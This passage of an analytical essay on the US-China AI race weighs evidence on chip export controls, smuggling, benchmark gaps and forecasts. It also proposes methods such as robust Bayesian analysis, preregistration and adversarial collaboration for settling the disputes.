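MiniMax and Zhipu are small companies, though, and China's technology giants can spend much more. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Overall, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that the United States has about six times as much computing power installed as Chinese firms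 can access at home and abroad.

Part of this gap comes from funding. Investors have given MiniMax far less money than they have given Anthropic, so it could not have matched Anthropic's spending even if Nvidia had been free to sell it anything. The tenfold figure therefore doesn't measure the effect of the controls.

Amodei's rule of thumb is that the cost of a given ability falls fourfold each year. Under that rule, each doubling of the computing gap adds roughly six months to the lag. Rhodium Group estimated that strict enforcement would double the gap to twelve to one in 2027. A seven-month lag would then grow to about thirteen months, well short of McGuire's "years".

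But the factor of four includes gains from better chips, which strict controls would deny to Chinese developers. If they gained only from better algorithms, which Amodei's team estimated in 2020 were improving by a factor of 1.68 a year, each doubling would add 16 months and the lag would be almost two years. Amodei thought algorithms had improved faster since 2020, so the lag would probably be somewhere in between. McGuire's forecast therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve as well as on how many chips Washington can keep out of China.

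### Too few chips to serve customers

A company trains a model once, but it needs more chips to run the model as more customers use it. When DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April, it admitted that it lacked the chips to serve the model to most customers. This is some of the most direct evidence that Chinese developers are short of computing, since a company gains little commercially by advertising the shortage. Moonshot seems to have had the same problem. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, it wanted data center capacity in Europe mainly to run its models, though it also asked about clusters for training.

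McGuire argued that V4's low price was irrelevant if DeepSeek couldn't supply the model. His colleague Michael Horowitz, in the same article, thought cheap, open models would spread widely even if they were only second best. Horowitz's view looks stronger for open-weight models, because any company with chips can run them. By October, DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter. The chip shortage probably limits DeepSeek's revenue more than it limits the use of its models.

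Prices also point to a shortage. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes financing documents seen by Bloomberg in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers for about $2 million each. Bloomberg estimated that this was four and a half times the American rate. A company would not pay that if it could easily get the same computing elsewhere. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any relationship with the servers' owner, a drone distributor.

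Beijing is partly responsible for the shortage. The Trump administration agreed last winter to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, but AsiaOne reported in November that about 600,000 of these chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Chinese officials didn't want to rely more on American technology. The price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000). The US loosened its rules on the H200 over that year, so Beijing's restrictions and rising demand must account for much of the increase.

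### How restricted chips reach Chinese companies

Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips by renting them in other countries and by smuggling them into China, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Renting was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was based in China. Grunewald estimated that rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing. If so, cutting off both would roughly double the American advantage, as Rhodium Group also found.

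The Singapore company Megaspeed may have done both. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses. It told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

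*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report, describes 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They cover $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, had placed a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and ordered 440 more, with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for $1.52 billion. Reuters found nothing in the documents that identified who had used the computing or showed hardware reaching China. The documents are good evidence that a large Chinese company was buying large amounts of advanced computing abroad, but they don't establish smuggling. Washington blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed on 23 November, and Alibaba denied that Apex had diverted any chips.

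The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia* reported that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former head, had helped arrange large shipments. Moon (2026), *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*, summarized Bloomberg's evidence of a smuggling network around her. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned in November over their relationship and returned 11 days later. Reuters could not verify the reports about her, and China calls the accusations groundless.

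Juniewicz instead compared customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) gave the highest estimate in *No Red Flags*, a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Estimate | Amount | Basis |
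|---|---|---|
| The Information | About 240,000 chips worth at least $7.5 billion | People who know Alice Huang |
| Juniewicz | About $3 billion through Malaysia in two years | Mismatched customs records |
| Nanos and colleagues | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis's own data |

The last figure is in units of power, but another case in Grunewald's article allows a rough conversion to dollars. A Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers that would have needed over 100 megawatts. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts corresponds to as much as $37 billion of hardware. This is nearly three times the total of the other two estimates and the Bangkok case, which may partly overlap. SemiAnalysis may have found much that reporters haven't, or its estimate may be too high. But even the lower estimates amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, far more than the roughly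 40,000 H200s that Grunewald thinks have entered mainland China under license.

### What hidden chips do to the earlier evidence

American officials have said that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. McGuire noted that DeepSeek named the chips it used for V3 but not for V4. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with the GB300, a Blackwell product, and of using more GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). Ferreira pointed out that this would have violated Chinese import controls as well as American export controls (*China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, 2026).

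If these claims are true, people who took V4 and K3 as proof that chips don't matter much have to think again. Suppose an analyst is weighing the hypothesis that clever engineering can make up for a shortage of chips. If it can, the analyst thinks a Chinese company has a 50 percent chance of producing a strong model in a given period, however many chips it has. If it can't, the chance is 50 percent with plenty of chips but only 10 percent with few. The likelihood ratio for one strong release is then

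0.5 / (0.1 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v)

where v is the probability that the company secretly had plenty of chips. The numbers are invented, but they show how quickly the evidence weakens:

| Probability of a large hidden supply | Likelihood ratio for one release | Combined ratio for three releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 46 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

An analyst who starts with even odds that engineering can make up for a chip shortage would be about 98 percent sure of it after three strong releases from companies that seemed short of chips. If the analyst then learned that all three companies probably had large hidden supplies, that figure would fall to about 56 percent, even though the models were just as good.

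The three best-known releases don't all deserve the same revision. DeepSeek's account of the chips behind V3, on which it built R1, is still fairly credible, so hidden chips would mainly mean that the company ran more experiments than outsiders thought. V4 deserves a larger revision. The evidence on K3 is mostly Kratsios's word. The rental documents that Bloomberg saw don't help, because Moonshot signed that deal in August, a month after releasing K3. The deal also covered only about 256 chips, since servers of that kind normally hold eight each.

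Hidden chips also weaken some arguments for export controls. Someone who cites smuggling to explain why Chinese models are so good can't also claim that the controls, as Washington has enforced them, kept the chips out. But smuggling makes it more plausible that tighter controls would do more, as McGuire claims. If China is seven months behind even with smuggled and rented computing, it would probably be further behind without it.

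### The argument that the controls bind

McGuire made the strongest case in April that chip limits hold Chinese developers back. DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind the best American models, the company couldn't serve it widely, and American officials believed that DeepSeek had needed banned chips. He inferred that Chinese developers still depend on American technology and that the controls helped to create the seven-month American lead.

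Another part of the case is that DeepSeek could legally buy the chips behind V3 and R1 because of the gap in the early rules that Gregory Allen described to Congress. R1's success therefore could not show that the later, tighter rules had failed.

Chinese companies also behave as if they need more chips. According to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026), Moonshot plans to make its next model, Kimi K4, much larger than K3 and has been looking for more Blackwell chips. An Alibaba subsidiary has committed billions of dollars to computing abroad. If engineering could replace chips cheaply, these companies would presumably spend more on engineers.

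Critics can reply that a seven-month lag could have other causes. American companies started earlier, have more money and pay researchers more. Epoch AI found that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The controls have become stricter since 2022, but the measured lag has not grown.

McGuire's side attributes the steady lag to smuggling, overseas rentals and distillation. In April, Epoch AI added the simpler explanation that the gap in computing hadn't changed much either. Both are reasonable, but loopholes can explain almost any lag while they remain open, so the first explanation can be tested only when Washington closes them.

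### The argument that the controls help China

Villasenor's argument has two parts, which need different evidence. The first is that scarcity makes Chinese developers more efficient. Epoch AI gave a reason to believe this. A company with little computing power has more to gain from a risky new design that saves a lot of it, while a company whose training runs are many times larger loses many times more if the design fails. Scarcity can produce designs like V4's new attention method, which lets it work with a million tokens of text using a fraction of V3's computation.

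But scarcity also makes it harder to find such designs. Most computing at AI companies goes into experiments, and researchers have to test an idea at large scale to know whether it works there. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the basic design of modern language models, also help developers with more computing more. Epoch AI noted that reasoning models and many other important advances came from the companies with the most computing. It concluded that developers short of chips probably don't find better methods faster.

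McGuire judged that Chinese companies were "largely keeping pace" with American ones in the efficiency of their algorithms. This is a good result for companies with less computing, but if scarcity gave them an advantage, they should be pulling ahead. K3 is a poor example of using computing efficiently because it needs an unusually large number of tokens.

The second part is that the controls push China to make its own chips. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, and the government has told companies that it prefers Chinese chips for running models. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, more than twice the total number of smuggled chips in The Information's report, are evidence of how much Beijing will give up for self-reliance.

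It is harder to show that the controls caused China to limit chip imports. China had made semiconductors a national priority years before 2022, so it might have limited imports anyway. Reuters reported that the H200 has abilities Chinese chips have yet to match. A supporter of the controls could add that Beijing is furthering their aim by refusing chips that Chinese companies want.

Rhodium Group estimated how much this matters. It considered a looser policy, in which Chinese firms rent computing through American cloud companies, and a strict one, in which Washington also stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The figures are the ratios of American to Chinese computing that it expects in 2030:

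| | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict policy | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

If Chinese chipmaking does badly regardless of American policy, strict controls more than triple the ratio, which by Amodei's rule of thumb adds about eleven months to China's lag. If it does well regardless, they add about four months. But Jensen Huang and others argue that strict controls would themselves make Chinese chipmaking do well. If they are right, the ratio is 5 to 1 under either a looser policy with slow Chinese growth or a strict policy with fast growth. The strict policy would then have gained nothing by 2030, and China would be less dependent on American chips.

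This is the most important disagreement about the controls, and past experience does little to settle it. Part of the answer may be that money and demand matter more to Chinese chipmakers than American policy does. If Beijing kept limiting imports, they would have a protected home market even under a looser American policy.

Someone who expects AI to change very quickly has less reason to worry about 2030. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. If the first country to do this gains a decisive lead, an extra year's advantage in 2027 could be worth more than keeping China dependent on American chips in later years. Huang treats this kind of AI as another step in normal progress. If he is right, a temporary lead is worth less, and a Chinese chip industry could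 do lasting damage to American companies. People who agree on every number in the table could therefore still want opposite policies because they expect AI to progress at different speeds.

### What would separate the two sides

The November rule on overseas data centers is the best test of chip limits so far because it closed the legal route of renting chips abroad, as McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. It had an immediate effect on at least one developer, Moonshot, which gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell computing in Indonesia that same week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

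Moonshot may find other chips, so losing a contract does not necessarily mean it will fall behind. Companies did most of the training for this winter's models before the rule existed, so a strong Chinese model in January would be weak evidence about the rule's effect. From the middle of 2027, the two sides should expect different results. If chips are the main limit, Chinese companies that relied on foreign data centers will probably release their big models later or make them smaller, and the lag should grow. If engineering and domestic chips can make up for the lost computing power, Kimi K4 should arrive roughly on schedule and at the size Moonshot planned.

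Slower Chinese releases could result from chip limits or from American companies' new defenses against distillation. Limits on serving customers are easier to interpret, since distillation helps a company train a model but doesn't provide the chips to run it. If DeepSeek and Moonshot start rationing access to their best models in 2027, a chip shortage is the likely reason. If they serve those models widely on Huawei chips, the controls will have lost much of their effect where Ball expected them to matter most.

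Looser chip limits would be informative too, but they haven't really been tried, because Beijing kept out most of the H200 chips that Washington allowed to be sold. If Beijing lets in the 600,000 chips from Hong Kong, analysts could see whether the companies that receive them catch up with American models faster than those that don't. The comparison would be imperfect, because officials would probably favor companies that were already doing well.

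Developers could also disclose which chips they trained on. A near-frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips, and documented well enough for others to check, would be much stronger evidence against the controls than V4 or K3. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips but hasn't said which chips it used for training.

Black-market prices may be the earliest sign of whether the November rule is working. At the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for a server with Blackwell chips. If the rule is working, the price should rise, because companies that have lost their overseas rentals will compete for smuggled servers. A fall would suggest that more chips are getting into China, or that Chinese buyers have found domestic chips that are nearly as good.

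## Which claims hold whichever assumptions are made

Some claims about the competition hold whichever side is right about copying, chips or unreleased models. A claim is robust if it holds across the reasonable range of measures, priors and background assumptions. Analysts who agree on little else can all rely on a robust claim, though later evidence can overturn it. A claim that isn't robust may still be true.

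To test a claim, an analyst states it precisely enough that it could be false, lists the disputed measures, priors and background assumptions, then varies them and records any that reverse the conclusion. That record is useful even when the claim fails, because it shows what the two sides need to investigate.

### Varying the assumptions

*An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, James Berger's 1994 survey, explains how to check whether a conclusion depends on the choice of prior. The analyst replaces a single prior with a range of reasonable ones and calculates the posterior for each. If the posteriors are close together, the choice of prior makes little difference.

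Analysts who start at 0.2 and 0.8, as in the first example, still disagree after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Raising the lower probability to 0.9 would require a ratio of 36.

An admission against interest, such as Moonshot's statement that Kimi K3 trailed the best American models, can be unusually strong evidence. Suppose a company would admit this half the time if it were true and one time in a hundred if it were false. The admission is then 50 times as likely if the American models are better, and an analyst who gave that only a 0.2 chance should move to 0.93. A boast is much weaker evidence, because companies boast whether or not they are ahead. The admission would also be weaker evidence if Moonshot had a reason to look modest, such as avoiding attention from Washington. If it would falsely admit weakness one time in ten, the ratio drops from 50 to 5, and the analyst should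 move only to 0.56.

A multiverse analysis repeats an analysis under many defensible choices to see how much the results depend on them. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the method in 2016 in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed a published study of women's menstrual cycles and their religious and political views, sorting the participants in many defensible ways, and found that the results depended heavily on the sorting. Such choices matter even when nobody is trying to reach a particular answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), 29 teams used the same records to test whether soccer referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty found a statistically significant effect and nine did not.

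The same approach works for a comparison of AI models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives percentage scores on nine tests for the strongest open-weight model of June 2026 and two American rivals:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (software, held-out) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
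| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 |

An analyst could average any combination of these tests, which gives 511 possible indexes. GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.2 on every test, so it is ahead on all 511, and no weighting of the tests could change that. Opus 4.8 is ahead of GLM-5.2 on 499, and the other 12 use only mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond.

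The 511 indexes overlap heavily, so they provide far fewer than 511 separate confirmations. The gaps on the mathematics tests are so small that a rerun might reverse some of them. More importantly, CAISI chose the nine tests, and they leave out front-end coding, where Chinese models have done best.

### Seven claims

The table applies this method to seven common claims.

| Claim | Does it hold? | What would reverse it |
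|---|---|---|
| The best public American models outperform the best public Chinese ones overall | Yes | Treating one skill, such as front-end coding, as "overall" |
| The lag is months and not years | Yes | American companies holding models back for a year and a half longer than Chinese ones do |
| Chinese models cost less for similar capability | Usually | Counting the cost of each hard task completed, or comparing with small American models |
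| The gap is closing | Since 2023, yes; since early 2025, unclear | A different starting date or unit |
| The export controls have worked | Unsettled | A different belief about China without the controls |
| The true frontier gap matches the public one | Unknown | A change in either country's release delays |
| One country is winning | No | A different definition of winning |

**The American lead in public models.** Kimi K3 is a harder test of the first claim than GLM-5.2. By scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model, on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. But Moonshot chose those benchmarks, which included no hacking tests or serious mathematics, and K3 still lost to Fable 5 on most of them. On the broader index from Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 scored 57 in July, behind Sol at 59 and Fable 5 at 60. By mid-September it had fallen from third to ninth,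 ABC News reported, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI released new models.

American models led Chinese ones on tests from the autumn, but the size of the lead varied. On LiveBench, the best Anthropic model was less than 3 percent ahead of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells data to AI developers, passes an attempt only if it meets 95 percent of the grading criteria. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8 percent of attempts. Eight other American models also finished ahead of the best Chinese one, Tencent's Hy4 Preview, which passed 1.6 percent, and Kimi K3 passed none. As a ratio of odds, the American lead was about 1.2 to 1 on LiveBench and 7 to 1 on *DAYJOB*. The 95 percent threshold exaggerates differences between models that might all produce useful drafts.

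Even sources that would prefer a different answer concede that China is behind. Moonshot has admitted it, and an article in the state-run China Daily celebrating how small the gap had become included Zhang Yaqin's estimate that China was two to three months behind.

**Chinese models are months, not years, behind American ones.** Estimates of K3's lag run from 1.2 months on the Artificial Analysis index to 6.1 months on Epoch AI's, where scaling01 compared the two countries' trends instead of individual models. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as a model six months older overall, and as one four months older in hacking. In its December tests of Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro, UK AISI also found a four-month lag in hacking. Ahmed's headline gives a larger figure, nine months.

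People with opposite aims have given the same estimate of how far Chinese models trail American ones. Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democrat on the House committee on China, put them potentially three to six months behind, and DeepSeek's researchers privately estimated the same.

Unreleased models could make the true lag longer than the public lag. But if the public lag is five months, the true lag would reach two years only if American companies held their models back 19 months longer than Chinese companies do. According to scaling01, Anthropic's documents show that its staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, three and a half months before the public got Fable 5.

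**Cost.** DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) quoted the technology specialist Alvin Graylin as saying that China builds comparable models for a tenth of the cost and prices them at a tenth of American frontier models. K3's list price is 30 percent of Fable 5's. GLM-5.2 costs about a tenth as much as Fable 5 but is clearly weaker. Gordon gave an even lower price for DeepSeek V4, $0.87 per million output tokens, which is exactly a quarter of the price CAISI used for V4 Pro in the spring. If Gordon's price is for the same model, V4 would look better against GPT-5.4 mini than it did in CAISI's comparison.

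The claim that cheaper models save money is fairly safe for routine work. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models could do many everyday tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price. On hard tasks, failures can cost more than tokens. Sonnet 5.5 passed the tax test almost seven times as often as Hy4 Preview, so Hy4 Preview would have to cost less than 15 percent as much per attempt to be cheaper per success. Even then, someone would have to find the successful attempts among many failures.

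Over three years, the American lead over Chinese models has shrunk on every major measure. The Next Web (2026) reported that American models led by 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023, and their lead on Epoch AI's index and Arena is also much smaller than it was then.

Whether the gap has narrowed since early 2025 depends on the measure. On Arena, the two countries were closer in February 2025 than in March 2026. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open models' lag had grown from three months in October 2025 to four, but UK AISI's estimate of the lag had become shorter. K3 then cut the gap on Epoch AI's index to about four and a half points, compared with an average of eight points for open models in Epoch AI's data for early 2026. In November, Z.ai's delayed flagship and DeepSeek's fear of losing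 access to distillation suggested a widening gap. Analysts who say the gap is closing should therefore specify the starting date they are using.

Nobody can observe China without the export controls, so their effect remains unsettled. There is better support for the narrower claim that Chinese developers have less computing power than they could use. Lin Junyang of Alibaba told a conference in January that American companies had ten to a hundred times as much, eWeek reported. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said her company "didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute". Both may have wanted to persuade Washington or Beijing to let them buy more chips, but DeepSeek's failure to serve V4 Pro widely supports their accounts. The narrower claim leaves open whether the controls caused the shortage.

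If Chinese companies released models immediately, Anthropic's delay of three and a half months would turn China's public lag of five months into a true lag of about eight and a half. But Chinese companies sometimes wait too. In August, Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights on safety grounds, which a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed no Chinese developer had publicly done before (ChinaTechNews, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). Such a delay doesn't hide much if customers can already use the model online. Anthropic's November pause on general releases probably makes the public lag a worse guide to the true lag than it was in July.

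The last claim, about which country is winning, fails because people mean different things by "winning." Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that American systems were still the most capable, while Chinese developers were gaining users abroad through lower prices. The Next Web noted that China also publishes more AI research than any other country. An analyst can accept all these facts and name either country as the winner.

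### How past forecasts have fared

Some analysts wrote down forecasts before the evidence arrived, which lets others check how they interpret it. Few gave probabilities, so most of these forecasts can only be marked right, wrong or unresolved.

| Forecast or estimate | Who and when | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model as powerful as Fable 5 will come only in early 2027 | Analysts, before July 2026 | Too slow for hacking; not settled for general ability |
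| China will match Anthropic's top model in 2026 | Tang Jie, June 2026 | Right for hacking; not shown for general ability |
| China is six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities | Dario Amodei, May 2026 | Near the low end, or too long |
| Moonshot will match Mythos Preview's general ability around 23 December 2026 | scaling01, July 2026 | Open |
| A Chinese developer will overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard | State of AI Report, 2025 | Right for one skill, wrong overall |
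| A Chinese company has less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders in three to five years | Chinese researchers, January 2026 | Open until 2029 to 2031 |
| China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek | Zhang Yaqin, looking back in October 2026 | Contradicted by Epoch AI's index |

Analysts who expected no Chinese model like Fable 5 until early 2027 were surprised by K3, but K3 probably didn't match Fable 5. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01's plausible range for Fable 5 was 158 to 165, which barely overlaps the range for K3. By October these analysts were clearly wrong about hacking, where K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a stronger model than Fable 5. That result also supports Tang Jie of Z.ai, who predicted in an online exchange with Elon Musk that China would match Anthropic's best model this year (Shen 2026, *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026*). No published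 result shows a Chinese model matching Anthropic's best in general ability.

Axios cited K3, released ten weeks after Amodei gave his estimate of six to twelve months, as a sign of how fast China was moving. But K3 did badly on hacking, according to UK AISI and CAISI, so it didn't refute his estimate. K3.1 Pro, a fairer test, came about six months after Mythos Preview, at the low end of Amodei's range. If Z.ai was right in August that GLM-5.3 rivaled Mythos 5 in cyber defense, the gap was closer to four months and the estimate was too long. But Z.ai was judging its own model, and defense is only part of the skill Amodei meant.

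scaling01's forecasts for Mythos Preview contradict each other. The best Chinese model can't arrive later than Moonshot's, yet the trend line for all Chinese models reaches the target two and a half months after the line for Moonshot alone. At least one line must be wrong, although fitting the data by country and fitting it by company are both defensible choices.

The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, predicted in 2025 that a Chinese developer would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. Before the grading, its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* required a win to cover broad ability, not just one kind of task, and to last through routine updates. Its *AI predictions for 2027* then counted the prediction as a hit because K3 reached first place on Arena's web development board, while noting that this was one task and not overall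 supremacy. By the earlier standard, the prediction failed. The report counted only two of its ten 2025 predictions as hits, so applying the earlier standard to this one would leave it with one.

Egypt Independent reported that at the January conference, Lin put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 percent at most, and called even that "very optimistic". Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful and thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*.

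One year without overtaking is only weak evidence about which forecast is right. If the chance is the same each year, a 20 percent chance of overtaking within four years is about 5 percent a year, and a 60 percent chance is about 20 percent a year. A year without overtaking is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under the 20 percent forecast as under the 60 percent one.

The forecast also needs a clearer definition of success, which eWeek described as overtaking American giants "such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind". In July, scaling01 found that Google was already behind Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index. If passing one of the giants on one index counts, a Chinese company had succeeded within six months.

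DW wrote that China had been up to five years behind and was now only a few months behind. Zhang made a similar claim, but with a starting gap of two to three years. On Epoch AI's index, China's lag has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. People may have expected China to need years to catch up, but its models were not measurably years behind. This error makes China's progress look much faster than it was. A fall from three years to three months suggests that China will take the lead almost immediately, while a fall from 14 months to about five suggests that it is catching up more slowly and may not reach parity.

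These errors go in both directions. Analysts were too slow to expect a strong Chinese model, and a prediction of broad Chinese leadership came true only in web development.

### Tests fixed in advance

The leaderboard case shows why analysts should decide what counts as success before they see the result. Medicine offers some evidence that doing so changes conclusions. In a 2015 paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since other things changed over the same period. But it makes it harder to pick a flattering outcome afterwards.

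CAISI already chooses its tests before it sees a model's results. It should also commit in advance to what it will publish. Khanna complained that CAISI had stopped publishing some results on Chinese models' ability to manipulate their outputs. If a testing body can decide what to publish after seeing the results, readers can't tell whether the missing ones would have supported the opposite conclusion.

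The body could also publish which country leads under every reasonable combination of tests. Readers who disagree about how to weight the tests could then look up the result for the combination they prefer.

### Forecasts with dates and probabilities

A useful forecast specifies a model or a score, a source for checking the result, a date and a probability. For example, an analyst could give the probability that a Chinese model will match or beat Fable 5's score of 160 on Epoch AI's index by 30 June 2027.

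The Brier score, a standard way of grading such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Lin's 20 percent forecast would score 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. One result can't show that a forecaster is good, so the method needs many questions.

Forecasting may also moderate opinions. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes found in 2019 that people who took part in forecasting tournaments ended up with more moderate political attitudes than a comparison group. Unlike many analysts of China, the participants were not defending views they had published over a career.

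Analysts can go further by saying how an event would change their minds. Someone who thinks the American lead is durable could state how likely they would consider a durable lead if the Fable 5 question resolved yes, and how likely if it resolved no.

### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on how they will interpret it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method and used it on his own work. In 2010, he and Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stops rising with income above about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later found that it keeps rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator, and reported in 2023 that happiness leveled off at around $100,000 for the unhappiest fifth or so of people and kept rising for most others.

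Part of the disagreement came from the earlier questions, which identified unhappy people well but barely distinguished among happy ones. AI tests also barely distinguish among the best models when they all score near 100 percent.

The method has also failed to narrow disagreement. In a 2024 study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 percent and the skeptics at 0.12 percent, and neither moved much towards the other. They did find a question that would be settled by 2030, and they expected its answer to close about a twentieth of the gap. Because their disagreement was about an event decades away that nobody can test today, it is more like the dispute over the export controls than the one over how good K3 is.

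Analysts who disagree about the US-China gap could start by working together on the part that can be measured. One who sees a lasting US lead and one who sees China catching up would each choose half of a new set of held-out tests, and they would agree on the models, the settings and the spending limit for each task. Both would write down their predictions and how each possible result would change their views. UK AISI could run the tests, since it is neither American nor Chinese, though it works closely with CAISI.

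The same pair could then agree on what they expect from the November chip rule and the new defenses against distillation, and publish the dates when they will check.
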